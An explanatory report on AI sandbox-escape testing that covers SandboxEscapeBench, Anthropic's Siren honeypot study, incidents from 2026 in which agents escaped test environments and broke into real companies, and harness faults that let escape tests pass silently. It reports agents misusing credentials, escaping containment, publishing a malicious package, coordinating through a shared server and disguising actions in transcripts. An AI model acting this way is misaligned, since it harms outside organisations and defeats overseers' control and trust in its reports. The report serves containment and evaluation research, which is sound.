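Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that a security test's environment must be more secure than the target inside it. In their fictional benchmark, an agent must find flaws in programs, and the answers are stored on the host, outside the agent's container. An agent that is good at finding flaws may notice that the container is easier to break than the programs, escape, read the answers and get a perfect score without analysing any of the programs.

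The requirement becomes harder to meet as the target becomes more secure. If the target is a carefully checked cryptographic library and the environment is an ordinary Linux machine, the environment is probably easier to break. A score measures the intended skill only if the intended route to the reward is easier for the agent than every other route.

To meet this condition, SandboxEscapeBench plants a weakness in the container and runs the container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws. The default password broke the condition, because logging in was easier than attacking the kernel. In 18 of 75 crashes during the long runs, the virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on its kernel. This suggests that the agent had reached that kernel and that only the hypervisor still separated it from the researchers' computer, although a crash is not an escape from the virtual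 machine. Marchand and colleagues treat attacks on the hypervisor as out of scope.

Nesting is harder when the target is a virtual machine. safety-research's *AgentEscapeBench* covers several real sandboxes, including Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and puts each attempt inside another virtual machine. If the inner and outer layers use the same virtualisation code, one flaw might let the agent escape both. A separate physical machine with no network connection would be a safer outer layer. AgentEscapeBench reruns the agent's attack in a fresh virtual machine before counting the escape, so changes the agent made to its first machine can't produce a false success.

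Abdelnabi and colleagues criticise current benchmarks for relying almost entirely on the agent's good behaviour rather than on protections built into the environment. They recommend strong isolation, separate privileges for the agent and the answers, and canaries whose appearance in the agent's work invalidates its score. In SandboxEscapeBench, a random string in the virtual machine's login banner could have revealed the two agents that logged in with default credentials, but the researchers would still have had to read transcripts to find the two that used a different kernel flaw.

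Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest a rough measure of security, which they say is not a guarantee. Testers would give an agent a budget to try to cheat. If it couldn't break the environment with, say, $10,000, they could treat the environment as secure enough for tasks that cost less than that to solve. The result can go out of date quickly, because a newer model may find for $100 a flaw that an older one missed with $10,000. Testers would therefore have to repeat the exercise with each stronger model before using the environment to evaluate it.

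## Siren: whether an agent takes a way out that was left open

In SandboxEscapeBench, the prompt tells the agent to escape. Most working agents are just given a job, and a hole in the sandbox is at most a shortcut to finishing it. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, which tests what its models do in that position. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) set out to learn what models do when they escape a sandbox, and why.

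### How Anthropic tempts the agent

Each scenario combines a sandbox, a task, a honeypot and some tempting text. Anthropic built 26 sandboxes, ranging from Linux namespaces and Docker containers to gVisor and full virtual machines. Each sandbox has a configuration mistake or a publicly known vulnerability. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Anthropic chose flaws that are easy to find. The result should therefore depend mainly on whether the model chooses to use the flaw, and much less on its hacking skill.

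The task is routine system administration, and in some scenarios the agent can't finish it without leaving the sandbox. The honeypot is something outside the sandbox that would help, such as an important file, a credential or a simulated internet service. It resembles a canary token more than a flag, because nobody tells the agent to fetch it.

The tempting text urges the agent to search thoroughly, stresses the stakes or adds a deadline, but never gives permission to leave the sandbox. Anthropic used Claude to write and try out these texts. AI judges then removed any that were unrealistic or authorised an exit.

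An agent that escapes lands in a second, hardened sandbox with no connection to the outside world, much as an agent in SandboxEscapeBench lands in a virtual machine. Anthropic ran six Claude models without its product safeguards to measure how the models themselves behave.

The 26 sandboxes yield more than 1,700 scenarios, an average of about 65 each. Many scenarios therefore share the same hole, so there are fewer independent results than scenarios.

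### Looking outside, using the honeypot and misusing it

Siren has three measures. An agent "reached outside" if it looked at, accessed or tried to access something beyond the sandbox. It "used" the honeypot if it did something with what it found. The use was "misaligned" if no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed it.

Suppose the task is to repair a backup job, and the password for the backup server is in a file on the host. An agent that lists the host's files has reached outside the sandbox. If it logs in to the server with the password, it has used the honeypot. Whether that use is misaligned depends on what the task and the surrounding text could reasonably mean. A harness can find both actions in a log, but it can't determine whether the use was misaligned by searching for a string.

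The four newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. They reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. If each model faced 1,700 scenarios, 0.6% would be about 10 cases and 25.8% about 440.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misaligned use in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, having concluded that its task allows this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security. That differs from trying to escape, but the credential is still misused.

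Some press reports confuse the measures. iXBT's *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives 0.6% to 1.6% as the share of cases in which the newest models tried to escape the sandbox, but the true share is at least 13 times as high. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* warns against this mistake.

Anthropic states that the rates don't estimate how often its models would do these things in real use. It designed the scenarios to tempt them, with an easy way out and something useful beyond it, and few ordinary jobs have both. Comparing the models is more informative than any single rate, because all six were tested in the same kind of scenario.

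### Why the newer models held back

Anthropic can't fully explain the drop in misaligned use. It had added examples of respecting boundaries to its supervised training data, which a model learns to imitate, and to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic credits this training with part of the improvement, but says it isn't enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2, whose use of the honeypots fell during reinforcement learning.

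Another possible cause is that the models suspected a test. The four newest models raised this possibility in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, including 67% for Sonnet 5.5. The two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The models that suspected a test more often also misused the honeypot less often.

That pattern has two possible explanations. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Or the newer training may have made the models both more restrained and more alert to tests, without one causing the other. Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell which is right. Comparing scenarios where one model voiced suspicion with those where it didn't would help only a little, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the least tempting, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

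Suspicion may instead make a model more likely to break out. According to iXBT, O'Rahilly said other Anthropic experiments had unexpectedly found that Claude may respect limits better when it thinks a situation is real. A model that believes it is in an exercise may think that breaking out is harmless or that the testers want it to escape. If so, Siren could overstate how often the models would leave a real sandbox.

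More realistic tools may not stop models from recognising a test. AISI tested whether three earlier Claude models would sabotage research. The models couldn't reliably distinguish real deployment tasks run through AISI's test software from the original deployment data, but they could still recognise the safety-relevant scenarios to some extent. In Siren, a way out left open next to exactly the right password could be a similar clue, however realistic the sandbox is.

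### Rules, reporting tools and a filter

The tempting text had some effect. Anthropic ran versions of the scenarios without the deadlines and stated costs, without the wording about searching and permissions, and without any tempting text. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, the wording about searching widely and thoroughly may have prompted models to reach outside the sandbox. Looking should be counted separately from misuse, because an agent told to look everywhere could easily assume that includes a folder on the host.

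Anthropic then tried adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The rules forbid the agent from reading host files outside its workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task or sending data to destinations that aren't allowed. The agent must also stop and tell someone if it lacks access that the task needs.

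This text cut the rate at which models reached outside by 68% to 96%. With it, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Given a cut of at least 68%, Mythos 5 must have reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without the text.

Siren's planted holes are of known kinds, so the six rules may work less well against a route that no rule describes. Anthropic has observed that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

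In another trial, Anthropic gave the models a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. The share of scenarios in which the models reached outside the sandbox fell by 7 to 33 percentage points. The largest drop must have been in an older model, because the newest models started at 32% or less. A second tool let a model see whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the newest models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios.

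The last measure was Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks each action against the user's request before it runs. Anthropic replayed the episodes of misaligned use through this filter, and it blocked the first command aimed at the honeypot in 96% to 100% of them. These rates may be too high because Anthropic had tuned the filter on the same episodes. The test covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including those that read files, bypass the filter.

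With the rules, the reporting tools and the filter together, five of the six models had no misaligned use, and Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.1%. The combination also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks they could have finished inside the sandbox. Anthropic adds that operators still have to configure and patch the sandbox properly, because these measures only make an escape less likely.

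### An untouched canary in a broken jail

These measures left every sandbox in Siren open throughout, but the number of agents that used the opening fell sharply. Siren therefore gives a rough idea of how often a tester who only watched an agent at work would mistake a broken sandbox for a sound one. The table uses the rates for the four newest models.

| What the agent received | Agent reached outside | Nobody tried the hole |
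|---|---|---|
| Task and tempting text | 21–32% | 68–79% |
| The same, with both reporting tools | 1.1–10% | 90–98.9% |
| The same, with the sandbox described and six rules | About 2% or less | About 98% or more |

In the last row, a harness that checked only for a leaked canary would report at least 98 passes in 100 runs, even though the jail had an easy way out. The canary would be untouched because the agent never went near it. Even the first row probably overstates how often the canary would leak, because "reached outside" includes agents that only looked around and might never have opened the file containing it.

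An operator could easily misread such a result. Suppose a company adds the six rules to its agents' instructions in the same week that it changes its container settings, and the alarms stop. The new settings may have closed the hole, or the agents may have stopped looking for it. The company would need an escape attempt made after the change to tell which, but its agents are now instructed not to make one.

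In auto mode, a command that the filter blocks never reaches the sandbox, so the run provides no evidence about the sandbox's own limits. Anyone testing the sandbox should switch the filter off and test the filter separately.

The harness also needs to log requests that reach the boundary, so that it can report a run with no escape attempts as "jail not tested". If the agent reports a flaw through a reporting tool and the testers confirm it, that should count as a failure of the jail, even though the canary is untouched.

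A scripted child process is better than an agent for testing the jail itself, because it makes the same attempt every time, whatever the system prompt contains, and can't suspect a test. Testers who also want an agent's ingenuity have to tell the agent to escape, as in SandboxEscapeBench, and confirm that it tried. If the model declines, as GPT-5.2 often seemed to, the run doesn't test the jail.

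Siren needs a control to distinguish agents that chose not to escape from agents that didn't notice the flaw. Choosing easy flaws makes it less likely that an agent missed one. Testers can check by running the same model in the same sandbox with explicit permission to leave. If it gets out then, it probably chose to stay in the earlier run.

Holes of this kind also occur by accident. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations, it found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a test of the sandbox itself, in which the company tells pre-release models to try to break out of its virtualisation software so that it can find and patch weaknesses. Anthropic also runs Siren on new models before deployment, but a good Siren score doesn't make the break-out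 test unnecessary.

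## The 2026 evaluation incidents: isolation that was assumed

Anthropic left the holes in Siren on purpose, but in the first seven months of 2026, AI models also got out of test environments that their operators believed were sealed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had mistakenly left internet access open in environments that Anthropic used. OpenAI had closed the direct route to the internet, but its agents got out through a package server they were allowed to use. Trying to connect directly to the internet before the run would have exposed Irregular's mistake, but OpenAI's environment would have passed the same test because it blocked direct connections.

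### A prompt in place of a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures the model's hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and fetch a flag. The company Irregular built some of these challenges. In the prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

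OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents across six runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
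| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it realised that the target was real |

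Six of the 141,006 runs in the review ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which agents use an open connection, because the count excludes any runs that used one without breaking in, and some runs may not have had one. But it shows that waiting for an agent to reveal a fault is unreliable. The first break-in happened in January, and nobody noticed the open connection until July. Siren's newest models also left most of the planted openings alone.

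The internal research model nearly ran the missing test itself. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Anyone reading the transcript at that point could have seen that the environment wasn't sealed.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. In September, it reassessed them and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a more accurate prompt might not have prevented its actions. Anthropic still believes that none of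 the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline, as intended.

### One connection attempt before the run

Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A very simple attempt to connect would almost certainly have been enough, since the agents used the connection for ordinary tasks such as opening an email account and uploading a package.

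The harness would start the environment exactly as for a real run, but with a hostile child process in place of the agent. The child would make the same kind of egress attempt as in the tests suggested for coding agents. If its canary reached the outside listener, or the positive control failed, the harness would not start the agent.

Anthropic says the open connection was on the machines Claude accessed during the evaluation. A hostile child process that runs only in the agent's starting container could miss a connection on a target machine the agent is supposed to take over, so the harness should run the child on every machine in the exercise.

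Ten-second probes on ten machines would add 100 seconds, or less than 0.3% of a ten-hour run. The runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Testers can also look up every invented domain and package name from outside the environment before a run. This would have exposed two problems. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because Irregular had given the fictional one the same name as an existing website. Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named an unregistered Python package, and it registered the name. Domain names ending in `.test` are safer because the internet's naming rules reserve that ending for testing. Both precautions make an agent less likely to mistake a stranger's system for its target, but neither blocks network access.

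### Other companies' models in the same position

An OpenAI model also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured environment that was meant to be isolated. The fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds Meta to the companies whose models compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May (Willison, 2026).

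Irregular insisted that its cases did not involve a "sandbox escape", which is right in the sense that no model had to break through anything. But the distinction does not matter for a test of the sandbox. The policy was that nothing should reach the internet, and a canary arriving at an outside listener would have proved that the environment did not enforce it.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating the summer's disclosures as one repeated failure. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI went beyond the bounds of its test because the list of permitted sites was too broad. A probe that tried only unlisted sites would have missed that. In another case, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and Mythos 5 then took unauthorised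 actions online. An egress test would not have revealed a fault, because the connection was part of the design.

### OpenAI's agents and the package server

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an environment with much stronger isolation than Irregular's. Agents ran in separate containers without direct internet access and worked on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. They installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package server. OpenAI ran its own copy so that the containers never had to contact public registries.

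Agents had been misusing this server since the spring. On 26 May some of them made it relay requests to the internet. In late June others gained administrator rights on it, and by 4 July their activity had overloaded it. OpenAI took the server offline, built a new one and blocked the routes it knew about.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online |
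| 6 July, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached a public website |
| 9 July | OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
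| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it began to shut the activity down |

If OpenAI had run an escape suite on the afternoon of 6 July, a direct connection would probably have failed, as it did on 9 July. Requests sent through the server using the agents' earlier methods would probably have failed too, because OpenAI had just blocked those methods. The suite could have reported a pass on every attempt, about 35 hours before agents reached the internet again.

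Those would not have been silent passes, because the child would have run, the refusals would have been real, and a positive control without the restrictions would have succeeded. The results would also have shown that the repairs worked. But the agents went on to use flaws in the server that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, so a suite of known attempts would not have covered them.

### Testing what the proxy itself can reach

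OpenAI could have tested what the proxy could reach without knowing any of the flaws. The usual egress test starts a child process inside the agent's container and checks whether it can get out. This test would instead assume that an attacker already controls the proxy, so the harness would start the child on the package server itself and have it send a canary to an outside listener. If the canary arrives, any flaw that lets an agent control the server's requests also gives the agent internet access.

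OpenAI's server would very probably have failed this test. Agents used the server to reach a bug-tracking site, Hugging Face and a public relay service, and a server that only fetches packages doesn't need most of those. A firewall that limited the server to a few package registries would have stopped such requests even with the server's flaws unfixed.

Such a limit would have left gaps. Registries accept uploads as well as downloads, as Mythos 5 showed with PyPI, so an agent might still have sent data out through one. The agents that later gained control of OpenAI's cloud accounts also created new entry points from the internet, which a firewall test from early July would not have covered. A server that holds a fixed collection of packages and has no outgoing connection is safer, but less convenient because someone has to choose the packages in advance. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory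 from the research environment.

The server also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could communicate without exploiting a flaw because, as METR notes, the minimal permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave messages.

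A test with two child processes could have caught the missing isolation. The harness starts them in separate sandboxes and gives a canary to only one. That child tries to leave the canary in any service the two share, and the other searches for it. They have to try more than ordinary files, because although the early messages in May were files, the agents put them in folder names after the rebuild. A suite that checked only whether one child could read the other's files might have passed.

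OpenAI had another approved route, a cache through which some agents could read web pages. In May, agents with access to it created a repository on Hugging Face, using login tokens that strangers had exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but the incident shows that testers should try to write through services intended for reading. The second-account check suggested after the Claude Cowork leak would work here too.

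### What testers can catch before, during and after a run

Only a test before the run can find a fault before an agent has used it. Monitoring during the run can catch behaviour that the tests didn't cover, provided someone or something stops the agent in time. A later review of transcripts can't prevent harm, but it can uncover incidents that everyone missed.

| Fault | Test before the run | Monitoring during the run | Review afterwards |
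|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access left open by mistake, as at Irregular | One attempt from each machine should reveal it | Could stop the first unexpected connection | Revealed it about six months after the first known break-in |
| Unknown flaws in an approved proxy, as at OpenAI | Known attempts could all fail; a test of the proxy's reach would show the danger | Produced alerts, but staff let the evaluation continue | Allowed OpenAI to reconstruct the attack |
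| List of permitted sites too generous, as in Moonshot AI's case | Probes of each permitted site could reveal it | Could flag misuse of a permitted site | Could reveal misuse |
| Internet access allowed on purpose, as at AISI | Nothing to find | Could stop actions outside the agent's task | Could reveal such actions |

OpenAI had several chances to act. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages on the server and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server both to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention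 to these warnings. In this case detection worked at least once, and the weakness was in how people responded.

Monitoring also has to be fast. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This would have helped against the Hugging Face attack, which unfolded over days. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. To prevent harm that happens this quickly, a monitor has to block the action before it happens.

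A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitor caught the behaviour reliably, but one set of monitors that checks transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated misled them too. The live monitor could do worse on a new kind of incident, since Anthropic already knew about these three when it ran the test. A rule that raises an alert whenever a supposedly sealed machine contacts a public address doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

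Reviewing transcripts after a run can find an incident only if the review covers that run. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling works poorly for rare events. A random 1% sample of all runs would have had only a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs in the four incidents. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

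The wide search was worthwhile because the victims might never have reported the intrusions. When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

Transcripts can also be wrong. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases METR saw were small. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Even so, a network traffic log kept outside the sandbox is better evidence of where an agent connected than the agent's own transcript.

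### What Anthropic changed

On 31 August Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as its one layer of defence. It had paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added more layers. One is a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal sandboxes to stronger isolation and extended its practice of having unreleased models attack its virtualisation software.

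Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules, and says it follows them itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and the access keys stay outside. Evaluators verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision. If it succeeds, it must stop and report.
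- Evaluators confirm that each challenge has a possible solution.
- The prompt states what the agent may and may not do, as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but a claim that there is no internet access is not.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the agent leaves its permitted scope.

The verification rule would have prevented the Irregular incidents only if evaluators had checked by attempting a connection, not just by reading the settings. Anthropic wants evaluators to run the escape trial without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This is sensible, since a successful escape would otherwise be dangerous, but the trial may then run on a different network from the evaluation, so it can't replace a connection attempt from the evaluation's own network.

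The requirement that a challenge be solvable seems to matter for isolation, judging by OpenAI's figures. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with impossible tasks had the strongest reason to look for a way around them. Unsolved tasks aren't always impossible, however, and METR points out that it can be hard to tell whether a given vulnerability allows an attack at all. If evaluators dropped every unsolved task, they would lose the ones that best distinguish the strongest models. Asking each task's author for a working solution, as SandboxEscapeBench's developers did, would be a better filter.

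### What OpenAI and Irregular changed, and who has checked

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required every job in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine, at first with no outgoing network access. In the longer term, it plans to put two independent layers of network restrictions around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It also intends to prevent jobs and compromised services from changing their own network limits, which its agents did in July.

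Two parts of the plan are close to an escape test suite. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and it is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments. OpenAI intends the attacks to cover supporting services as well as sandboxes, so they could target the package server's successors. It lists all this under "Changes made" but describes several of the items as still in development.

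Outsiders have examined parts of OpenAI's account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading agents' messages and transcripts to investigate how the agents behaved. Their remit did not include OpenAI's report or its planned repairs, so METR's review is not evidence that the new sandboxes work. JFrog helped to reproduce the flaws in its software and to confirm that the patches fixed them. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and suggest improvements. OpenAI's August report doesn't mention any outsider trying to escape from the rebuilt environment.

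Anthropic was in a similar position in September. It had signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents. Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't mention testing the new sandboxes.

Irregular has disclosed the least. In August it published a post-mortem that attributed the incidents partly to internet access the company had provided unintentionally, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular also argued that models need internet access to have their abilities fully tested. CTech reports that the company is strengthening its environments, monitoring and containment, and is setting up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. Irregular also promised a white paper on safe evaluation but gave no date.

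The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objected that Irregular had given no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and set no criteria for checking them independently. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular maintained that it had no active problems, although its audit was still under way. Irregular could answer much of this criticism by publishing the connection test it runs before each evaluation and letting clients run the same test from inside the environment, using their own canary and listener.

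## How an escape test can pass without testing the jail

A connection test like the one suggested for Irregular is useless if it reports a pass without trying to connect. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in an automatic check that had to pass before developers could release a new version of a monitoring system. The check counted violations and passed if it found none. In one run a database was not ready, so neither of the two tests for false alarms ran, and only six of the eight consistency tests did. The check found no violations in the results it had, so it passed after 48 seconds, and it kept passing for about two weeks.

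An escape suite can also pass without testing the jail if it looks for leaked canaries only in attempts that returned a result. If no attempt returns a result, the suite finds no leaks and passes.

### Where a silent pass gets in

The fault can lie at any stage of the test, from starting the child to reading its output.

| What went wrong | Why the harness sees no escape | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The child never ran | Its output is empty | The child prints a fresh random string just before the attempt |
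| The test was skipped | Nobody made the attempt | The build fails on any skip or wrong test count |
| The jail was never applied, or covers only some tools | No attempt uses the unprotected route | The harness makes attempts through every tool the real program has |
| The canary was absent or unreadable anyway | The read would fail on any machine | A positive control without the jail |
| Something else blocked the attempt, such as an offline test machine | The canary could not have arrived | A listener outside the jail that must record the control's canary |
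| The oracle missed an encoded or shortened canary | The canary is in the output in another form | The harness runs the oracle on known leaks in altered forms |
| The harness counted a timeout or crash as a block | The child returned no canary | The harness accepts only the expected error, and the child must also complete an allowed operation |

A child that never starts can look like one that the jail stopped. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, tested a program that checks bundles of evidence for tampering. A script ran the program on 16 tampered bundles and reported that it had refused them all. The program had actually failed to start each time, with exit code 127, but the script counted any code other than 0 as a refusal. Codex's network tests use a similar rule. Months later, a wrong path caused the same false result with exit code 2. This time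 Hill caught it because the test also required the program to accept an untampered bundle, and it didn't.

In an escape test, the control is an operation that the jail allows. The child first reads a file that the policy permits, then tries to read a forbidden one. If the first read fails, either the child is broken or the jail blocks everything, so a failed second read is weak evidence that the jail enforces the policy.

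Skipped tests are harder to notice because the harness may be working as intended. Hill's project had 14 tests that needed files from other repositories, and all 14 were skipped. An automatic job downloaded the files for six of them, but a setting repeated part of the folder's name, so those tests looked in the wrong place. For the other eight, the job's settings gave no file location. The job's log did not include a count of skipped tests.

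Jeon fixed this by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which fails the build. The check also compares the number of completed tests with the number defined. The next build failed on the same six of eight tests that had been passing for two weeks.

If a harness derives the expected number of tests from the test definitions, nobody needs to update it when they add a test. But this would not help with the Codex test file that compiles only on Linux. On a Mac, that file defines no tests and runs none, so both counts are zero and they match. A harness therefore also needs a fixed minimum number of tests that someone has to lower deliberately.

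Saved results can also hide the fact that a test didn't run. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a study of tools that use AI models to search code for security flaws, describes one tool that reuses a saved verdict even after the tool has changed. An escape suite that did this could report a pass from an earlier version of the jail without testing the current one.

### When the jail covers the wrong process

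A missing jail usually shows up in the test results, because a working escape attempt succeeds and the harness reports a breach. It goes undetected when no attempt takes the unprotected route.

Two examples come from *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026), a benchmark that measures how different instructions change the work of coding agents. A comment in one of its checking programs stated that the program ran in a sandbox, but Hickey searched the file and found no other trace of one.

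The second fault was in the sandbox around the agents, which covered shell commands but not the agents' file-reading tool. A probe had checked whether the agents could read stored credentials, but it passed because it used only shell commands. Hickey added a block for the file-reading tool and tested it with a canary, which appeared in the agent's final message without the block but not with it.

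Hickey also searched 278 transcripts from one part of the project and found no agent that had used the tool on a forbidden path, so watching the agents for leaks would not have revealed the gap.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for measuring sandboxes, requires a record that the relevant control was active during the run. That record would have shown that the checking program had no sandbox. It might have been misleading for the file-reading tool, because the sandbox was active but the tool was outside it. The harness has to make the same attempt through each tool, because a refusal from one tool is not evidence that another would refuse.

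### Blocks that come from somewhere else

A test machine without internet access passes every egress test, even if the jail doesn't work. *RecreationWorld* partly guards against this before each run by checking that the agent can still reach the AI model it needs and that direct access to a forbidden address fails. The run starts only if both checks pass, but the second check is skipped if no forbidden address would be reachable without the jail. A suite meant to test the jail should fail if there is no such address.

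The timing of the control also matters. If the harness runs it in the morning and the network fails at noon, every network escape test that afternoon passes, even if the jail doesn't block network access. Running the control just before and just after the jailed attempt makes this unlikely, but requires one more run.

The harness can count a timeout in a network test as a firewall block if the same message reached the listener in both control runs. It should treat a timeout in a file test as an unknown outcome, because a jail that blocks a read normally returns an error immediately.

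A forbidden command that produces no error message may have succeeded. In the sandbox tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a shell command counted as denied only if its output contained a genuine denial marker. One command deleted a decoy file outside the permitted workspace, with exit code 0 and no denial marker. Treating the missing marker as inconclusive would have been safe here, but only checking the decoy could prove the breach. The researchers also had to fix four faults in how their test commands reached the sandbox before they could trust the results.

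### Canaries that come back changed

Small differences in text can make an oracle give the wrong result. Hill recounts that Ami and colleagues found a security tool that flagged the outdated cipher "DES" but not "des". A harness that searches for an exact canary would likewise miss it if the child printed it in capitals.

Suppose the canary is 32 hexadecimal characters long, and a log keeps only the first 20 characters of each line. A search for the whole canary finds nothing. A search that ignores case and accepts any 16 consecutive characters of the canary finds the leak, with almost no false alarms. The canary contains 17 such sequences, so a random 16-character sequence has a 17 in 2^64 chance of matching one. Even in a million random hexadecimal characters, the chance of an accidental match is below one in a trillion.

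A plain-text search for the canary misses an encoded copy. Testers can find out which leaks their harness detects by leaking the canary on purpose. In this control run, the child sends the canary unchanged, in capitals, cut in half, and in each encoding the suite is supposed to recognise. The harness must report a breach every time. If it misses one form, a pass doesn't rule out leaks in that form.

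### Reading the control and the jailed run together

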